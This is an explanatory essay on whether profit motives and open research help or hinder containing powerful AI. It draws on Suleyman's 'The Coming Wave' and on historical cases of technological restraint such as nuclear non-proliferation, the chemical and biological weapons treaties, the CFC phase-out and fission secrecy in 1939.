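# Whether commercial incentives and open research can limit the spread of powerful AI

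## What would it mean to contain AI?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), containment means keeping the technology's development, possession or use within enforceable limits, including being able to slow or stop it. The word was used earlier for the Cold War strategy that grew out of a 1946 telegram in which the American diplomat George Kennan urged Washington to resist every extension of Soviet influence. In AI it is most closely associated with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A passage of the book reprinted in Rowe's *From the Page* (2025) extends this to any stage of development or deployment.

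Containment differs from restraint, which is a decision by those able to develop, publish or sell a technology not to do so, or to delay. A company that shelves a finished model shows restraint, but it has not contained the technology if a rival can release an equivalent the next month. Both are meant to limit spread, the growth in the number of actors able to use a given capability (much of the literature calls this proliferation or diffusion). AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both ordinary and seriously harmful uses. The ability to find flaws in a program, for example, helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. A plain ban would therefore also prevent a great deal of beneficial use.

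Containing AI can also mean securing and controlling a single system. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses the word this way when discussing a system that keeps getting smarter than people. This problem is separate from spread, because a perfectly obedient model can still reach people who want to do harm with it.

### How a model is made, and what there is to limit

A model like the one behind ChatGPT begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers with random values. The developer gathers data, mostly text and code, and runs it through the numbers on thousands of specialised chips. At each step the model predicts the next fragment of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the numbers encode a good deal of grammar, fact and skill. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and tasks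 that a program can mark turns the model into an assistant and usually teaches it to refuse certain requests.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. But the weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it has the model without having paid for the training.

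A government or a company could try to limit four things. The first is the development of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, which a state might restrict through licences or the supply of chips. The second is possession of the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own or a partner's servers, where it can watch what customers do and cut them off, while anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The third is access to a hosted model, meaning who may have an account and which functions they may use. The fourth is harmful use, which police, courts and automatic filters can act against even where everybody has the model.

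People who argue about containment often have different items on this list in mind. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin asked Suleyman whether training enormous models at Inflection, the company he founded and ran at the time, was speeding up the very race he feared. Suleyman answered that the main threat to the state was the proliferation of power, not the existence of the models. A reader objected in a comment below the published highlights that selling access to a model gives much of its power to everyone anyway. Suleyman's answer works if the aim is to limit possession, but the reader has a point if the aim is to limit access, at least for abilities that the seller doesn't monitor and block.

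### The routes by which capability spreads

A capability can pass from one developer to others in at least seven ways.

- Published methods. Papers, code and technical reports give a competent team the recipe, though the team must still find the data and the compute.
- Released weights. This is the most complete transfer, because the recipient gets the result of the training for nothing. The developer cannot recall the file, and a recipient can retrain the model until it stops refusing.
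- Sold access. Customers gain the use of a closed model while the weights stay put. The seller can withdraw the service later.
- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Sold access makes this possible, so a closed model can leak through its own answers.
- Theft of weights, code or training plans, by an outside intruder or by an employee.
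- Movement of staff. Researchers who change employers take with them a knowledge of what worked and, often more useful, of what failed.
- Independent reinvention. A rival that knows a thing can be done, and has the resources, may simply work out its own way of doing it.

Developers alone decide whether to release a model's weights or sell access to it. They have partial control over theft and distillation, and almost none over whether others build a similar model themselves. The value of any one restriction therefore depends heavily on substitutes, meaning other ways to get a comparable capability, so restricting one model does little if a slightly weaker one is free to download.

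It is also why so much policy focuses on chokepoints, the inputs or steps that few actors control and without which nobody can make or use the technology. Advanced chips are the usual example. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview about the book, Suleyman argued that human control would remain possible because AI runs on chips and fibre-optic cables, and that the reasoning behind export controls on China could also be applied at home to limit who develops the most powerful systems. However, controlling chips restricts training more than use, because running a finished model takes far less compute than making it. Once a model's weights are public, chip controls are therefore much less effective at limiting its use.

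### A moving frontier or a fixed capability

A policy to contain AI can try to keep a rival behind the frontier, meaning the best AI at the time, or it can try to keep a fixed capability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, out of the wrong hands. A measure that achieves one of these goals can fail at the other.

Suppose a leading laboratory's model first finds such flaws reliably in January, and followers' or open-weight models can do the same six months later. Now suppose that controls on chips double this lag to twelve months. The policy succeeds in keeping followers further behind the frontier, since they stay a year behind instead of six months for as long as the controls last. But it delays their ability to find these flaws by six months, from July to the next January. After that, they can find the flaws as reliably as the leader first did, however far ahead the leader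 has moved by then.

Containment can also meet the fixed target while missing the frontier target. If every developer of open-weight models left certain data on pathogens out of training, and nobody could easily put it back, skill in that one area might stay scarce for years while the same developers caught up with the frontier in everything else.

The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026)* argues that export controls on key components may extend a period of American monopoly, but not indefinitely, and that the time is useful for anticipating what happens when the technology spreads. It adds that buying time too often becomes an end in itself. That criticism is serious for a fixed capability, because the delay is only as useful as what people do with it. Defenders can prepare in the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which the policy researcher Helen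 Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

Much of the pessimism about containing AI concerns the spread of a fixed level of capability. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), Suleyman said that about 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, and that the falling cost of compute made it likely or even inevitable that 200 million people could do so within a decade. This forecast is at least arguable for models at the 2023 level, since matching an existing capability tends to get cheaper, but it makes little sense for frontier models, because the leading developers spend more on each new one and 200 million people cannot all keep up with them.

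### Why Suleyman thinks containment looks impossible

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue from history that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads widely. They allow few exceptions, and nuclear weapons are only a partial one. They think AI is harder to contain than most technologies because it is useful for nearly everything, improves very fast, lets small groups have outsized effects, and acts with growing autonomy.

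The book also names three incentives: competition between states, enormous financial rewards, and an open, distributed culture of research. Winter (2024), in a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, finds national pride and ego in the book's fuller treatment too. A government that holds back fears giving another state an advantage, and a company that holds back forgoes money that a competitor will collect. Because researchers publish their work, neither could be sure of confining an idea even if it wanted to.

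Regulation doesn't remove these pressures. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, calls it essential but insufficient: it won't stop motivated bad actors, fundamentally change an unpredictable research system, or offer companies an alternative to the rewards available to them. He also argues that states want both to own the technology and to restrain it, and that these aims conflict.

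The book is equally pessimistic about the alternative. It warns that watching everyone closely enough to stop the spread could produce a surveillance state, and that societies that give up on new technology tend to stagnate and collapse. Its central argument is therefore that containing the technology looks impossible, but people must find a way to do it anyway. The need for containment is not evidence that it can be achieved, so the case for feasibility has to come from somewhere else.

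Suleyman pictures containment as guardrails at many levels, strong enough in theory to stop a runaway catastrophe, rather than as a sealed box. The extract lists questions for judging how containable a technology is, and AI looks hard to contain on most of them. It is general, more digital than physical, and falling in price, and it promises a large strategic advantage. But one question is whether there are constraints on resources or engineering, and Suleyman notes that chips depend on specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge, which helps containment in the near term.

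The rest of the case is a programme of ten steps that runs outward from technical safety and audits to governments, treaties and public movements. Three of them bear on chips, profit and openness:

- The third step is to use chokepoints, chips above all, to slow development. Suleyman claims only that this works for a time and in some areas.
- The fifth concerns business. The 80,000 Hours summary has laboratories guided by "motives other than profit", which is a little stronger than the book's proposal to build a social purpose into profitable companies. Inflection was itself a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside returns to shareholders.
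- The eighth asks for a self-critical culture in which laboratories admit openly when something isn't working. This calls for more disclosure, and none of the ten headings is a ban on publishing research.

Suleyman is much more restrictive about releasing models. He told Wiblin that continuing to open-source every new generation of frontier models would put destabilising tools in everybody's hands. He meant future systems, two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023. A critic had compared preventing this to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman called the comparison "absolutely spot on" but insisted that people still had to discuss the problem.

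### A strong diagnosis and thin remedies

Reviewers tended to find the ten steps much weaker than the chapters before them. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs find three-quarters of the book a compelling argument that containment is "not possible", but call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is the call for an Apollo programme on AI safety. They argue that putting a man on the moon was a hard problem with a clear finish, while an international safety programme would be closer to ending poverty, where people disagree about the goal and every partial solution changes the problem. They are more favourable to the steps on government and treaties, where they see European and American lawmakers already making attempts, but doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development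 elsewhere.

In a Guardian review of September 2023, Scott Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, saw no reason why AI companies would spend 20% of their research budgets on safety, as Suleyman wants, instead of on getting products to market. He also found no account of how a treaty against proliferation would be enforced, apart from a remark in the book about "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders", which he disliked. Picciano, who reposted the review on a City University of New York site, also expected the main obstacles to be the profit motive and the large number of companies building AI applications.

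Shapiro also disputed the diagnosis. He wrote that AI research had stalled before and might stall again, and that ordinary legal and cultural resistance would slow the worst uses. A stall now looks less likely. His point about resistance is more useful, because it means that containment doesn't have to depend on a grand plan.

Suleyman responds to the criticism that his plan is thin by saying that no single measure is enough. His tenth step, coherence, requires the other nine to reinforce one another, and according to Winter he has described the book as a provocation and invited readers to improve the plan. The measures can support one another, since an audit is more useful when a regulator can act on its findings, and a treaty is easier to verify when few factories make the chips. But this doesn't answer Shapiro's question. If companies have no reason to adopt the nine measures, combining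 them doesn't create one, and someone still has to give companies a reason to adopt them.

### Profit and openness, read two ways

The book presents profit and open research as forces that defeat containment, because companies sell whatever they can build, researchers publish whatever they find, and anyone who abstains changes little. Suleyman told Wiblin that staying out himself would not make the models any less likely to appear. By November 2025 he was rejecting talk of a race, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Chinese institutions were pursuing similar ambitions. In an essay that month, he conceded that there was a collective action problem, because less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely.

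The same forces could also limit the spread of powerful AI. A company that earns its money by selling access to its models has a reason to keep their weights and its methods secret. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* reports that DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models and holds papers back for six months to protect its competitive advantage. The article deplores this secrecy, but it closes one route by which AI could spread. Customers may also favor caution. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* suggests that Microsoft's clients would accept average intelligence if it were extremely reliable, though a reliable model also sells more widely than an erratic one.

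Openness could also help contain AI, because outsiders can find faults in a model only if they know something about it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on its assessed risk and demonstrated safety. It also reports that developers have no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

Each of these possibilities has a drawback. With secrecy for profit, the obvious one is that a company may ask for limits on the spread of AI to shut out competitors. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* makes that objection to American frontier laboratories, arguing that they should win customers with better products and not ask the government to exclude open-source developers from the market.

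## Which valuable or dangerous technologies have been held back before?

Suleyman argues from history that useful technologies almost always spread, so his case depends a good deal on how many exceptions there are. There are quite a few. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test. Chemical companies have all but stopped making the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Several governments could afford to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and none has done it. The reasons vary from case to case, but five features explain much of the difference:

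- A physical chokepoint, such as a scarce material or machine.
- Ease of detection, meaning whether outsiders can catch a cheat early enough to act.
- Who profits. It matters whether the people who would have to hold back lose money by it, and whether anyone could have collected the technology's value in the first place.
- Substitutes, which can work in either direction. A harmless substitute makes a technology cheap to give up, while an equally dangerous one lets people get around the restriction.
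- The cost of one failure. Some limits do most of their work even if a few people break them, and others are worthless after a single breach.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and weapon designers usually want about 90%. Reaching that level typically takes thousands of centrifuges running for months. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to breed it in a reactor and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Physicists could not keep fission research secret for long, but the material stayed scarce, and analysts still estimate how many bombs a state could build from how much of it the state has. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm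 peace research institute SIPRI, North Korea has possibly assembled around 60 warheads and has enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. Much of the inspectors' work is comparing a plant's records with the uranium and plutonium actually there. They use seals, cameras and samples to check that none has gone missing.

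In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) traces this warning to a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China, India, Israel and South Africa ever built one, although Israel has never admitted it and South Africa dismantled its six. McNamara had thought that Canada could test a weapon within one or two years, Sweden within two or three, and West Germany within four or five.

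The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the gap between 25 states and nine. Lavoy also describes a 1985 American intelligence memorandum, whose main explanation was that governments in developing countries had less reason to want the bomb than analysts had once thought. McNamara himself had rated the motivation of Canada and Japan as very low. American protection also reduced West Germany's and Japan's need for their own bomb. But according to the memorandum, a weapons programme had also become more costly and less rewarding, and Lavoy counts the non-proliferation regime among the causes.

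Older American assessments, published by the National Security Archive (2005), concluded that treaties and test bans could restrain a national programme but could not stop a determined government. That seems about right. Inspections and the scarcity of fissile material made a bomb harder to build, and most governments were not determined enough to persist. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who researches AI law and governance, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The 1945 bomb is a fixed level of technology that has stayed rare for eighty years, which counts against the idea that any given level of technology must eventually become cheap and common.

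But inspections had limits. India produced its 1974 test device in supposedly peaceful facilities, and Lavoy reports that American analysts trusted the safeguards less afterwards. Membership in the treaty is also voluntary. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left, according to the Council for a Livable World.

Commerce also weakened controls on nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from Western firms, often by exploiting gaps in export rules. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using front companies in Dubai and later a factory in Malaysia. Libya also received drawings for a bomb. Khan's network shows that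 a supply chokepoint works only while the people who can supply the equipment refuse to sell it. But his customers still had to make the machines work, and Libya never did. Much of its equipment was still in crates when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has weakened. In May 2026, its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a deadlock over a single regional issue, this time Iran. By the end, negotiators had dropped even their expressions of concern about North Korea, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. So far, disarmament has suffered more than non-proliferation.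 Existing nuclear states are expanding and modernising their arsenals, but their number has stayed at nine since North Korea's first test in 2006.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical weapons have a much weaker chokepoint, because ordinary industry uses many of the same ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ballpoint-pen ink, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, therefore covers civilian factories. It sorts chemicals into lists by their danger and peaceful uses, requires companies to declare what they make, and lets an international body inspect their factories.

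The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it meant paperwork, visits from inspectors and some risk to trade secrets. Chemical weapons were a negligible market, and the industry's reputation was poor. A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people in 1984, and Western companies had sold Iraq ingredients for the gas it used against Iranians and Kurds. Industry experts also helped design the inspection rules and took part in trial inspections, which let them make sure the rules protected confidential information.

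Chemical companies' strongest commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention was that it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The companies gave up almost nothing by accepting the ban. While the US Senate was deciding whether to ratify the convention, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if it refused.

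The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well at eliminating stockpiles and less well at preventing use. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. But Syria's government joined the convention in 2013 and later attacked its own people with sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is an everyday industrial chemical, so no treaty can remove it as a substitute for sarin. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin without a state's help and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

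The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop or possess biological weapons but provides for no inspectors to check that they comply. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

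Biological weapons are hard to detect because a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and a small sample of a pathogen is enough to grow more. Commercial interests made detection harder. When governments negotiated an inspection system in the 1990s, American drug companies opposed routine visits because they feared for their trade secrets, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Drug companies faced no trade penalty, so they had less reason than the chemical industry to accept inspections.

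The ban on biological weapons has still been a partial success. No state admits to having a biological weapons programme, and most states probably don't have one. But giving up the weapons was also a fairly small sacrifice. When Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, his advisers doubted the weapons' military value, and the country already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

### How restraint became profitable for DuPont

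The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best test of whether profit can favour restraint. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the evidence but promised to stop production if scientists showed that CFCs threatened health.

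At first, DuPont's research into alternatives to CFCs depended on the regulation it expected. The company began this research in the 1970s, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where cheap replacements already existed. Around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely, DuPont almost stopped the research. The best candidates for refrigeration would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more.

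In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. The science had become harder to dismiss after British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before. The company also feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave the rest of the market to European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind everyone. A legal limit would also create customers for expensive alternatives. CFCs were an old, low-margin product that brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while the alternatives were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete.

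But the prospect of profit did not make DuPont support a complete ban. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify an immediate end to production. Less than three weeks later, after an expert panel that included NASA scientists reported that ozone was already declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere, the company promised to phase out CFCs entirely. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they moved the deadline earlier.

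Regulation therefore started the process, because the market for substitutes existed only once companies expected a limit. Substitutes then made it much easier for governments to tighten the rules. But profit alone doesn't explain the result. DuPont had no finished replacement refrigerant when it changed its position, and much of the reduction came from measures that earned the company nothing, such as recycling or cleaning circuit boards with water.

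CFCs were also easier to control because a limited number of chemical plants made them and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Instruments around the world can measure the gases in the air, which allowed scientists to detect illegal production of one of them in 2018 and later trace much of it to eastern China. The illegal production slowed the recovery of the ozone layer a little but did not undo it, because the damage depends on the total amount released.

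### Valuable technologies that people passed up

Most people lose nothing when a weapon is given up. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know whether people also pass up technologies that would benefit them greatly. Its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes CFCs and various weapons, but only as plausible cases that the group had not investigated. Jeffrey Heninger studied three other technologies in detail for the group.

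Geoengineering involves the largest sums. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Any single actor would gain far less. He estimates a net gain of around $10 billion a year for a large country and only a marginal gain for oil companies, and notes that a coastal city would do as well or better by building levees.

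Heninger argues that scientists held the technology back by discouraging research. Before 2006, publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had passed 50. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult because most climate scientists opposed them, funders followed the scientists' advice, and environmental groups campaigned against individual projects. Governments would not use the method without evidence that it was safe, which they could not get without experiments.

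Heninger's second study, which has the same title, covers nuclear power. AI Impacts (2023) contrasts France, which gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, with three countries that turned away from them:

- In the United States, regulators kept adding safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Apart from two units in Georgia, the country had completed no reactor begun after 1978.
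- Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Closing half of them cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, plus 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution, against a benefit of $0.2 billion.
- Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, when 94% rejected a plan for new reactors.

Heninger estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of US electricity would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent up to 20,000 deaths. The savings depend on the assumption that American reactors could become far cheaper under different rules, and they nearly disappear if nuclear power replaces natural gas instead of coal. Replacing gas would still prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

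Human challenge trials are the third case. Researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is much faster than waiting for natural infections. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives, or only 20,000 lives by a different method of calculation. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate estimate that the trials would have sped up licensing by one to eight months. More than 38,000 people offered to take part, but the first trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

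In all three cases, the people who could block the technology had little to gain from approving it. An ethics board may face a scandal if it approves a dangerous trial, but it gets little credit for a trial that saves lives and no blame for deaths caused by delay. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the group's summary of the three studies, finds that regulators can hold back even enormous benefits in these conditions, especially where a strong social norm stops people from defying the regulators. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing in medicine as well as its approval. The summary also says that governments and companies will break norms when they can do it in secret, and gives Soviet biological weapons as the best example.

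A serious weakness in this evidence is the uncertainty about who could have captured the value, which the summary calls the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For instance, a reactor's owner cannot charge everyone who benefits from cleaner air. The group's publications disagree about vaccines. Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by finishing two months earlier, but the summary expresses doubt about this because demand was not changing that quickly.

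Events since 2023 strengthen this doubt. In geoengineering, DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) reports that the company Make Sunsets has released 213 balloons, too few to affect the climate, and sells "cooling credits". Another company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $75 million in total, according to SRM360, a website that follows the field. SRM360's *Stardust* reports that the company plans to patent its particles and win government contracts to spread them. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* reports that the company has given up some secrecy by publishing what the particles are made of, in order to persuade governments that the particles are safe.

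Stardust reportedly has no current plans for outdoor tests, so restraint hasn't broken down. But investors became interested once somebody proposed a way to get paid. Nuclear power is changing in a similar way. AI companies now want reactors to supply their data centres, and the AI Now Institute argues in *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* that the US government is fast-tracking nuclear development at the expense of safety. These rich customers have given politicians a reason to reconsider decades-old rules.

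Governments can also stop companies from profiting from a technology without stopping research on it. DW gives the example of fertilising the ocean with iron to make plankton absorb more carbon. Several American start-ups had planned to sell carbon credits from this, until international rules in 2013 banned commercial use but still allowed research.

### Is the spread of technology inevitable?

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that people should relinquish technologies too dangerous to develop. The usual reply is that they can't, because if one developer holds back, someone less scrupulous will build the technology instead. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay gives the broadest historical answer to this objection, listing dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought their development inevitable.

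Some of his examples are unplanned delays. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Others were deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

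The obvious objection is that many of these technologies were not worth having, so dropping them took little restraint. Early electric cars had poor batteries, which explains their decline at least as well as Maas's suggestion that buyers found petrol cars more masculine. The American military put millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, and they worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy, expensive and dangerous, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary.

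Maas accepts that the people in charge sometimes did think the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, but he warns against assuming they always did. We forget the weapons that states didn't build, and once a project is dead it is easy to conclude that it never could have worked. In a few cases he finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

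A list of this kind can't show how often restraint works. That would require counting all the technologies that people seriously tried to hold back and seeing how many spread anyway, which nobody has done. Maas is right that forgotten projects may make restraint look rarer than it is, but a researcher who looks for successes will also tend to find them.

These cases are enough to reject the strongest form of inevitability, the claim that people always build whatever is possible and useful. Italy, for example, could have built reactors and chose not to. But none of the successful cases of restraint above clearly contradicts a weaker claim, that a technology will probably spread if its makers can keep most of the profit, it requires no scarce input, and outsiders cannot easily see who is using it. Nuclear weapons required a scarce input, CFC producers could sell something else, and hardly anyone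 could capture the value of geoengineering.

It is also much easier to stop people from developing a new technology than to take a working one away from its users. The scientists Heninger describes could obstruct geoengineering because the field was small and nobody's business depended on it. The CFC ban seems to fit this pattern, since governments waited to ban most uses until replacements were in sight.

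### How AI compares

A physical chokepoint helped to limit nuclear weapons, and AI has one too, but only at the training stage. On the other features that make a technology easier to limit, AI compares poorly with most of the technologies that were successfully held back.

| Feature | Where it helped most | Where it helped least | AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoint | Nuclear weapons: fissile material is scarce | Biological weapons: a small sample of a pathogen multiplies | Mixed: training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, running a finished one far fewer | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
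| Ease of detection | CFCs: instruments measure them in the air | Biological weapons: the same equipment makes vaccines | Mixed: large data centres are visible, but their work is not | A data centre can switch from harmless to dangerous work without any visible change |
| Who profits | CFCs: producers could sell the replacements | Khan's network: sellers earned money by spreading the technology | Poor: companies earn money from the capability itself | Large private returns arrive long before development is complete |
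| Substitutes | CFCs: other chemicals and methods did the same jobs | Chemical weapons: attackers can use ordinary chlorine | Poor: rival models offer another route, and no harmless product does everything a general model does | The same model serves both harmless and harmful purposes |
| Cost of one failure | CFCs: one illegal plant does limited damage | Biological weapons: one release could start an epidemic | Uncertain: limited for most misuse, possibly global for the most powerful systems | A developer cannot recall weights that have leaked |

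Governments have tried to restrict chips through export controls, but chips are a weaker chokepoint than fissile material. A state that buys centrifuge drawings from someone like A. Q. Khan still has to spend years enriching uranium, and each additional bomb needs more of it. But somebody who obtains a model's weights can skip the training and give copies to a thousand others. In this respect weights are more like a pathogen than plutonium, though a computer file is much easier to send than a pathogen.

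AI development may also be hard to detect. According to AI Impacts' summary, everyone can see when somebody starts building a nuclear power plant, but a data centre that trains an AI may be hard to tell apart from one that updates a search engine. Inspectors could in principle check what the chips are doing, as they check the contents of a chemical plant. But the chemical industry accepted inspections because weapons were not part of its business, whereas an AI developer's training runs are among its most valuable secrets.

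A harmless substitute for frontier AI is hard to imagine because the technology has so many uses. CFCs had a handful of uses, and engineers found an alternative for each. A frontier model that finds software flaws also writes software, answers questions and drafts contracts, often using the same underlying skills. A developer that left only knowledge of pathogens out of its model would come closest to DuPont's position, because it would still have a product to sell and less reason to resist a rule that also bound its competitors.

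Profit is perhaps the largest difference between AI and the technologies that were held back before. Maas observes that past restraint often involved projects that were far from completion and might not succeed, had no profitable uses along the way, and were controlled by a single institution. AI has many developers, and each improvement attracts customers who help pay for the next. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. It may be unclear whether anyone was really tempted to develop the earlier technologies, but companies are clearly tempted to develop AI.

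Finally, partial restraint achieves less with AI than with nuclear power. Two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, so each plant a country doesn't build reduces the danger, and Italy got most of what its voters wanted even though France kept building. According to the summary, however, a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough. Even for lesser dangers, banning a model at home gives a country little protection if a developer elsewhere releases the weights.

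## Has withholding scientific knowledge ever worked?

The limits described so far were mostly on materials, factories and the use of a technology. Scientists and governments have also tried to limit knowledge, which is harder because one publication can end a secret for good. They have sometimes succeeded, usually for months or a few years. Agreeing not to do an experiment is very different from withholding its result, because it leaves no result to leak.

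### Fission, 1939–40

Splitting a uranium nucleus with a neutron releases a great deal of energy. If the nucleus also gives off more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which could drive a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. After news of fission reached him in New York in January 1939, he asked that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the extra neutrons did appear, according to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*.

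*Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, describes what happened next. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But in March, after the Columbia group had found the neutrons, he gave way to colleagues who wanted secrecy and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers.

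On 31 March Szilard and his friends sent a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that they would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a competing laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate. The main person still to persuade was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was the only other team doing a similar experiment.

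Joliot-Curie refused. His team had already published that fission releases neutrons, and he believed in open science. The French also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop industrial nuclear power. A news release had also wrongly announced that the Washington laboratory had found the same neutrons, so it seemed too late for secrecy.

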